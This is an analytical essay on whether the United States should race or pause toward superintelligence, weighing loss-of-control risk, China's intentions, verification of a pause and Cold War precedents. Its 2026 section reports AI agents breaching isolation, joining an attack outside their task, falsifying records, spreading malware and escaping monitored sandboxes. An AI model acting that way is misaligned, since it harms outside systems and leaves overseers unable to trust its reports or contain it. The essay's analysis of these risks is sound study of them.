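The best-known expert estimates come from a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%.

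A disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. The wording therefore seems to have greatly affected the answers, so neither figure is precise enough to settle a close comparison between racing and stopping.

The survey also predates the most important recent advances. Its respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research but also gives researchers more capable systems to study, so it isn't clear how the same people would answer today.

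Governments also need an estimate of how much the risk depends on racing, which the survey did not cover. One researcher who answers 10% might put the risk at 18% in a race and 2% without one, while another might put it at 10% either way. The first has a strong reason to support a joint stop, but the second has almost none unless more time would help.

### What happened in 2026

By 2026 researchers could study failures in real systems. The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei took place in July, during a cybersecurity test of AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined the attack, although they recognised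 it was outside their task.

The agents seem to have been trying to get passing scores on the test, which included tasks that were impossible to complete properly. Together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. They also falsified parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Wijk and colleagues, who work for the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, because the records were so long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack a warning shot and reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

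Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in four incidents that the company assessed in September. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Another model stopped once it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

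In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to do harm to complete a task. A faulty setup cannot explain every incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August. Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took unauthorised actions.

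Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. But OpenAI's agents had coordinated with each other and falsified records, so Anthropic's findings do not show that such behaviour is rare elsewhere. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still high, and models may behave differently outside a simulation.

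Developers usually rely on monitors, often other AI models, to catch bad behaviour that training has not removed. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that alignment "is not solved" and that oversight was therefore becoming more important. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

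凤凰网, a Chinese news site, reports some of the figures. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any reasoning. For the best model tested before it, the equivalent was problems that would take a strong student about six minutes. The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

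The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The models were following instructions, so the test measured their ability to escape rather than their inclination to.

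None of this amounts to loss of control, because the damage was limited and developers could still shut down and retrain the models. But the incidents weaken the common reassurances that developers will discover dangerous tendencies before they release a model and that people will be able to see what it does afterwards. Anthropic's own tests before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

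How much this evidence should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected. Suppose a person began with a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence. If they think such incidents are twice as likely if control will eventually fail as if it won't, their estimate should rise to about 18%. If they think the incidents are equally likely either way, it should stay at 10%.

### Why the two estimates are linked

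Katzke and Futerman argued that AI that improved fast enough to be decisive would also be harder to control. The table below illustrates this with a leader six months ahead of its rival, assuming both countries' AI doubles in capability at the same steady rate. The figures are only illustrative, because capability is not really a single number.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with its rival's | Time to study a system before one twice as capable appears |
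|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 12 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 3 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 1 month |

A six-month lead is worth little at the slowest rate of progress, when researchers have a year to learn how to control each new system, but it might bring dominance at the fastest, when they have only a month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with AI at each level of capability.

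They add that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls its AI. Suppose that very fast progress would give the leader a 40% chance of losing control, and a 60% chance of dominance if it kept control. Its overall chance of dominance would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which is lower than its chance of losing control. A government that cites the 60% as a reason to race should also consider the risk of losing control.

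The link would be weaker if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, because a month of that research at the fastest rate might then achieve as much as a year at the slowest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this would be enough, because some protections depend on legislation and diplomacy, which AI cannot speed up nearly as much.

Loss of control is also possible without an intelligence explosion. Even if each system did what its users wanted, competition could lead governments and companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI until people could no longer take them back. Fearon's countermeasures would not prevent this, because they are meant to keep out a foreign attacker, and the AI would already be running the country's own institutions. So people could lose control of AI even if leading turned out to be worth little.

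### What would change the estimates

Some findings would affect only one of the estimates, and others would affect both.

| Finding | Value of leading | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led research keeps accelerating despite limits on chips and electricity | Higher | Higher |
| Followers still catch up within months after AI takes over most research | Lower | Little change |
| Navies can reliably track submarines despite decoys and other countermeasures | Higher | Little change |
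| Safety tests correctly predict how several generations of models behave after release | Higher, because a winner could rely on its AI | Lower |
| AI systems resist shutdown outside staged tests | Lower, because a winner might not keep control | Higher |
| Monitors catch new models as reliably as old ones | Little change | Lower |

Racing would look most attractive if AI research kept accelerating and safety tests became reliable. The case for stopping would look stronger if followers kept catching up with the leader and AI systems began to resist correction.

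The most informative evidence might come too late to help. No country can rehearse a disarming strike on its rival, and people might discover only when they try to correct a superintelligence that it will not accept correction. Until then, governments have to rely on indirect signs, such as how well developers' safety tests predict what their models will do. Those tests predicted poorly what models did in the 2026 incidents.

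## Whether China is racing, would reciprocate and could be caught cheating

Governments have only indirect signs of China's intentions. People who object to stopping alone assume that China would keep going, and American officials often treat this as settled. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that quotes him, thought it would be foolish not to use talks with Beijing to test whether China would pause.

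Bessent could be right even if China is not racing. A country can develop AI at a moderate speed, with no plan to reach superintelligence first, and still refuse to stop.

### Signs that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk and governance, studied the belief that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a 2026 paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting this story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. These companies gain if fear of China keeps regulation light. That is a reason to distrust them, but their claim could still be true, so the evidence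 from China matters more.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out some of that evidence in The Wire China in the second half of 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government was trying to get businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. It also promised private companies stronger rights in a law of April 2025, an unlikely step for a state preparing to take over its AI industry for a crash programme.

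Some later evidence supports this view. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). The Jamestown Foundation quotes Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warning against "blindly rushing" into AI. He was worried about waste, since provinces that copied each other's projects could end up with overcapacity and bad debts.

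At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi also called for better measures "to forestall loss of control", the danger that matters most for a joint stop, and for a global system of governance based on consensus. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a July memo that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compiled to show China's willingness to cooperate. A collection made for that purpose will leave out less promising signals, but a warning from Xi himself is still some evidence of that willingness.

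### Signs that it may be

The clearest Chinese plan to build superintelligence comes from Alibaba. On 24 February 2025 the company pledged at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on both in the previous decade (Fortune, 2025). On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages on the way to superintelligence: general intelligence, autonomous action and systems that improve themselves. He promised to spend more than the company had pledged, according to TechNode (2025), and expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

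Wu was also selling cloud services, and $53 billion over three years is only about $18 billion a year. But his third stage is the kind of development that a superintelligence taboo would be most meant to prevent. If the American government stopped its own companies, Chinese companies could overtake them by carrying on with plans like Wu's, without a state crash programme.

State policy is harder to interpret. In March 2026 the government released the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030 and is, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, the first since American controls on advanced chips began. On 24 April DeepSeek released its V4 model, which Zhang (2026) sees as part of Beijing's effort to build a self-sufficient AI industry, from chips to software. Days later, the Chinese authorities blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. A government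 might do these things to prepare for a race or because it fears losing access to foreign technology.

China also plans to restrict some of its own AI exports. FDD (2026) reports that in July the Commerce Ministry discussed controls on open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

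The October draft weakens one argument that China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI competition has so far lacked the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has loosened some controls, for instance by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The draft moves China somewhat closer to the nuclear pattern, although its exemption for open models is unlike anything in nuclear policy.

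Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while the Chinese state has so far seemed more interested in AI adoption and self-sufficiency. The best evidence about the state is from 2025 and early 2026, before AI progress sped up that summer, so it may already be out of date. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing because Americans keep saying it already is.

This evidence supports a joint stop more than it supports stopping alone. If China's leaders place little value on reaching superintelligence first, they have less to give up in a deal. For the same reason, a smaller winner's advantage made a joint pause easier to justify in Roussel and colleagues' model. But even if China is only following at its usual speed, it would still catch up if the United States halted.

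### How China received the slowdown proposals

Amodei's September essay called for a global slowdown and for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

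The Commerce Ministry went further and called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, argued that the proposal contradicts itself because Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

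Some Chinese experts saw no real difference between Amodei and his American opponents. In a *Global Times* report of 16 September, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms expert Ma Jihua argued that US officials want to preserve American dominance and that technology companies want to stop Chinese competitors from catching up. He predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks, which is weak evidence against that prediction.

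*Global Times* chooses experts who support the government's position, so their comments are better evidence of Beijing's public line than of what Chinese researchers privately think. The experts were also responding to a slowdown and chip controls offered together, so their comments don't show how China would respond to a slowdown alone. Fudan University's centre on global AI governance explained the reasoning behind another proposal, for a verified pause that laboratories in several countries would begin together, without calling it containment.

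The suspicion has some basis. Suppose the two countries normally develop AI at the same speed, but American labs slow to three quarters of that speed while tighter chip controls slow Chinese labs to half. The American lead would then grow by a quarter of a month every month, even though American labs had slowed down too. A Chinese official who cared about relative gains would see that as an American advance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, whom Castillo and Chan quote, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricts China's access to computing power at the same time.

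Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, made a similar criticism in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He argues that controls aimed at China have blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without Chinese companies. He also fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

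American supporters of pacing can't easily drop the controls, however, because they rely on the lead in computing power to let America slow down without falling behind. The controls help maintain a larger lead but make an American offer to slow down less believable. One compromise, consistent with Osgood's method, would be to keep existing controls but add no new ones while China considers its response to an American slowdown.

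Beijing has been more receptive to talks with Washington. On 26 September, twelve days after Guo's remarks, both governments said they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. They differed over the dialogue's name, which the White House gave as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government as the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both names refer to AI in general, not to talks on limiting superintelligence.

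Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. By November, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. China's willingness to talk is encouraging, but talking commits it to very little. Nobody knows whether China would match an American slowdown, because the American government has not offered one.

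### Catching a violation in time

A state that restrains itself needs to discover cheating early enough to respond, but it does not need to trust its rival completely. Suppose the United States and China have both stopped, and one of them secretly resumes. If the other takes four months to notice and two more to restart its own research, the cheater gains six months of progress. Assuming both work at the same speed, that gives the cheater a six-month lead if the two were level when they stopped, but only lets it catch up if the other side was six months ahead.

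A country with a six-month lead that needs two months to restart has four months to detect a violation. If its intelligence services have a 30% chance each month of finding a hidden project, they have about a 24% chance of missing it for all four months. If the monthly chance is 10%, the chance of missing it rises to about 66%. A government can improve its position by detecting cheating faster or by keeping its research teams and data centres ready to resume. The second is often easier because it does not depend on the rival's cooperation.

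How long detection takes depends heavily on the kind of violation.

| Violation | What might reveal it | How easy it is to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Building a very large data centre | Construction, power lines and cooling equipment | Very hard |
| Moving imported chips to a secret site | Sales records and checks on where chips are | Hard if the checks work |
| Using a known data centre for banned training | Inspectors or monitoring devices inside it | Fairly easy without access |
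| Training on a small or scattered group of chips | Leaks from staff, or gaps in chip records | Easy |
| Finding better algorithms | Leaks, or researchers who suddenly stop publishing | Very easy |

Several proposals would make AI chips easier to track. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The bill is meant to keep American chips out of China, but similar checks could help two countries verify a joint stop. The checks would cover fewer of China's chips as it replaced American ones with its own, unless it agreed to the same checks on those.

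*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent methods, which rely on security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people, such as whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat every method in use, which is much harder than defeating one. But much of the equipment still needs development, and whistleblowing would probably work less well in a closed state such as China, since the Soviet Union, which was also closed, kept its biological weapons programme secret for years.

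Better algorithms are the hardest problem because they also make the other violations easier to hide. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, and researchers cut that number to a third each year. The run would need about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four. Inspectors would then have to find something that fits in an ordinary building instead of a giant data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

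An agreement could slow this process by capping the computing power that labs use for experiments, as Larsen and Dean propose, but it could not stop researchers from thinking. Verification therefore looks good enough to support a joint stop for some years, but one meant to last decades would need increasingly strict monitoring.

For now, outsiders can learn roughly what Chinese companies can do by testing the open models those companies release. If Chinese labs began to keep their best models secret, American analysts would lose this evidence and might reasonably take the change as a warning sign.

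### Restraint backed by sabotage

A state might also avoid the sucker's payoff by threatening to stop its rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state to see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. The threatened state would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling training runs or, if that failed, by attacking data centres. If every government expected this response, none would seek a monopoly.

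Their strategy combines MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and other uncontrolled actors, and to stay competitive with other states. The threat of sabotage is attractive because it requires neither trust nor a treaty. A country that held back could still use it to keep its rival from winning.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, who criticised the idea with two colleagues, doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's estimates suggest, a partial attack that destroyed 80% of a country's AI chips would leave its research running at about 45% of its previous speed. That would be a serious delay, but it might not be worth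 a war with a nuclear power.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a country would go to war over activity that appears harmless, especially while many leaders still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a much smaller shift in power than superintelligence might bring.

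A threat of sabotage also needs a clear line that the rival must not cross. AI improves in many small steps, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable, so Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If each government had a 1% chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed the line, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years would be about 70%. Most of these mistakes might not lead to an attack, but any one of them could.

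MAIM therefore works best against a fairly narrow set of projects, those dangerous enough to justify the risk of war, large enough to find and slow enough to stop. If a small team made a sudden breakthrough, the other side might learn of it too late. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage a state close to superintelligence to speed up.

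A threat to resume development is milder and easier to believe than a military threat. A government that has stopped can tell its rival that it will restart if it finds evidence of cheating, and it can carry out that threat on its own territory. If it wrongly concluded that the rival had cheated, it would restart a race, which is bad but easier to reverse than a war. The threat is weaker against a rival that thinks it can win before the other side catches up, so it still depends on detecting cheating early.

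### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps over a longer period, and to arrive in some fields well before others. New drugs would still need testing, and new machines would still need factories. Neither country would suddenly gain an absolute advantage, so neither would have good reason to launch a desperate attack. He reports that Chinese experts also tend to see the competition as gradual, and to consider widespread use of AI as important as having the best model.

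Under Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and make its society much harder to damage. Mazarr considers this last part the most important. It includes better cybersecurity, protected power and water systems, plans for running essential services after an attack, and work on alignment and control.

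| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Expected danger | A sudden bid for dominance | Many separate threats that build up gradually |
| Policy towards a rival's AI projects | Sabotage them if they threaten dominance | Promise not to attack them |
| Protection against falling behind | The rival fears an attack | The state keeps up and can survive an attack |
| Limit on building superintelligence | Enforced by threats | None |

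He argues that this is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither had a good reason to strike first. In Jervis's terms, resilience reduces the harm from being cheated. If a country's power grid and armed forces could survive an attack by a rival with better AI, that country could take more risks to cooperate.

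Mazarr proposes restraint in attacking rivals and in using AI to dominate them. Both countries would continue to develop more powerful systems, so his plan is not a substitute for a superintelligence taboo. It would also give much less protection if progress turned out to be sudden, or if either country lost control of a system that no amount of preparation could contain. He accepts that leaders might act dangerously if they believed, even wrongly, that a decisive moment was near.

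Part of Mazarr's plan could be combined with a joint stop, because a country with stronger defences can safely wait longer for proof of cheating. But Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from attack, which would make violations harder to detect. Two countries that wanted a verifiable stop would do better to reinforce their data centres and keep them open to inspectors.

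## What unilateral restraint cost in the past

At least six times during the Cold War, a government held back on a weapon before it knew whether its rival would do the same. In 1949, American scientists advised President Truman not to build the hydrogen bomb, but he rejected the advice, so nobody can know how much restraint would have hurt the United States. Of these weapons, people at the time thought only the hydrogen bomb might decide the contest between the superpowers, so it is the closest precedent for superintelligence.

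### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission urged an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs.

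All eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort. In the same report, though, they recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and supported "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little hydrogen fuel. They wanted to give up one new kind of weapon and keep improving the old kind, much as a superintelligence taboo would not restrict weaker AI.

They disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to promise never to build the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from developing one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as a hydrogen bomb in answering a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack. Oppenheimer confirmed at a 1954 security hearing, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*,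 that they had opposed the programme itself and not just a crash programme. He added that they had told the commission their opposition could not be permanent.

The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, favoured conditional restraint. They wanted the president to condemn the weapon and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if another country broke the pledge.

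The commissioners were divided too, with three of the five against developing the bomb. In a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they asked Truman whether to develop a weapon that could obliterate 100 or more square miles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. On 31 January 1950, Truman discussed the question with his three senior advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when all three advisers nodded, he said "we have no choice".

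Soviet leaders had been interested in the hydrogen bomb for years. In October 1945 the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about a possible superbomb, and by 1948 Soviet spies had supplied information on American research. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered work on a full-scale device. The timing suggests that the announcement added urgency to a project already under way.

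Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a leading dissident, thought American restraint would have failed. In a passage reproduced by the online encyclopedia EncycloSearch, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and that either way they would have avoided the trap and taken advantage of the mistake. Sakharov was a young scientist at the time and did not make policy, but he knew the programme first-hand and had no reason to defend Stalin's government. His judgement is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's idea, because a joint pledge would have required Stalin to make a commitment that the United States could check.

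Sakharov's view also leaves open how much the Soviet Union could have gained. Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting, it might never have had time to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the committee's advice basically correct. In his book *The Advisors*, he concluded that the United States would have had plenty of time to catch up even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet test.

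The length of the American lead on the hydrogen bomb depends partly on which Soviet test counts. The United States set off its first true hydrogen explosion on 1 November 1952. Less than ten months later, on 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on Sakharov's "layer cake" design. The website sakharov.space gives its yield as 400 kilotons. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), this device was a large boosted atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until three years after the first American test.

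A rough calculation supports York. The United States took 33 months from Truman's decision to its first test. If it had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and taken as long, it would have tested its own bomb in about May 1956, roughly six months after the Soviet Union tested a comparable one. During that gap it would still have had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. In 1953 it already had more than 1,000, while the Soviet Union had about 120.

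York's and Sakharov's judgements are compatible. The Soviet Union would probably have exploited American restraint, but the United States could probably have restrained itself safely even so. York, however, was judging with hindsight. When Truman made his decision in January 1950, nobody in Washington knew how quickly Soviet scientists would succeed, or even whether the weapon would work. A government deciding about superintelligence today faces about as much uncertainty.

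McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, revisited Truman's decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found York persuasive on the technology but not on the politics. He thought any president would have suffered severe political damage if the United States had chosen to stay out and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough. He believed the decision was correct on the evidence available to Truman.

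Bundy complained that Truman's advisers had given him only two options, to build the bomb as fast as possible or to give it up alone. They could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. The Americans had detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory, so they could have checked compliance the same way. Since nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, a ban on tests would have come close to a ban on the weapon. Both sides could have continued theoretical research, which would have limited the loss if the agreement failed.

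Fermi and Rabi had proposed the essence of this idea, but no record shows that anyone asked them to elaborate on it. Bundy blames the missed chance on secrecy, narrow staff work, deep distrust of the Soviet Union, and a quarrel so bitter that Oppenheimer's and Strauss's sides stopped looking for a middle course. The chance was also brief, because a test ban could keep hydrogen bombs out of the world only if it came before the first test. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the Second World War, privately urged officials as senior as the secretary of state to take this last chance, but nobody asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose.

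Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban, or that an agreement would have lasted. His case is still a good one, because the United States could have proposed a ban while its theorists carried on working, and it would have lost little time if the Soviets had refused. Supporters of a joint stop on superintelligence can make the same argument for asking China, although a stop would be harder to verify.

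### Nuclear testing

The superpowers first tried restraint on nuclear testing in 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so stopping then would have been a much smaller sacrifice for Moscow than for Washington. The United States carried out 35 tests in the Pacific that spring and summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

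In August President Eisenhower offered in turn to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. After two final Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped for almost 34 months, without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

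The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. That autumn it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes a long time to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still in Geneva negotiating a permanent test ban.

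The United States learned immediately that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, but needed time to respond. It tested underground on 15 September 1961 but did not begin a new atmospheric series until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed. The delay did not put the country in serious danger, because it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. American intelligence had just concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 intercontinental missile launchers.

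President Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. On 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. This pledge was also uninspected, but it covered only explosions that other countries could detect from outside the United States. Forty-five days later, negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

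Kennedy's announcement only partly explains the success. The governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and people around the world were worried about radioactive fallout. Osgood's supporters can fairly cite the episode as a case where announcing a first step worked, but it was a step towards something the Soviet Union already wanted.

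The United States gave up very little. It moved its testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Having learned from the slow recovery of 1961–62, the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the country kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its ability to detect foreign ones. A country that paused its AI research could take similar precautions, as long as it did not use them to continue the research under another name.

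Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests was less successful. It began on 6 August 1985, and he extended it several times. The Reagan administration refused to join, saying that the United States needed tests to keep its arsenal reliable and that the Soviet Union had just completed a series. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

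Gorbachev received the sucker's payoff for almost 19 months, as the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests while the United States continued them, but the result was not very bad for him. The Soviet Union lost some time in developing new warheads and kept an arsenal that could destroy the United States. It also gained some credibility. In the summer of 1986, a private American group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, a kind of monitoring that Moscow had long resisted. The monitoring did not persuade Reagan to stop testing, but it gave American supporters of a ban better evidence that a treaty could work.

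The testing moratoria of 1958 and 1985 had the same weakness. A state that stops just after completing a series of tests gives up little at first, so its rival has good reason to doubt its motives. The doubts should fade as the pause continues and the state gives up more, but by then it may be losing patience. A company that paused AI training the week after releasing a new model would face similar suspicion.

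### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The United States destroyed its stockpile and converted its facilities without waiting for a Soviet promise, but continued to study defences. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning only biological weapons, but changed its position in 1971. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty came into force in March 1975.

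Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

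The convention did little to prevent this. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. The United States suspected violations, especially after an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. In the mid-1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* concluded that the Soviet Union had gone far beyond what the convention allowed. But according to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the full size of the programme became known only through defections in 1989 and 1992. For almost 18 years, then, the United States lacked a clear picture of what its rival was doing.

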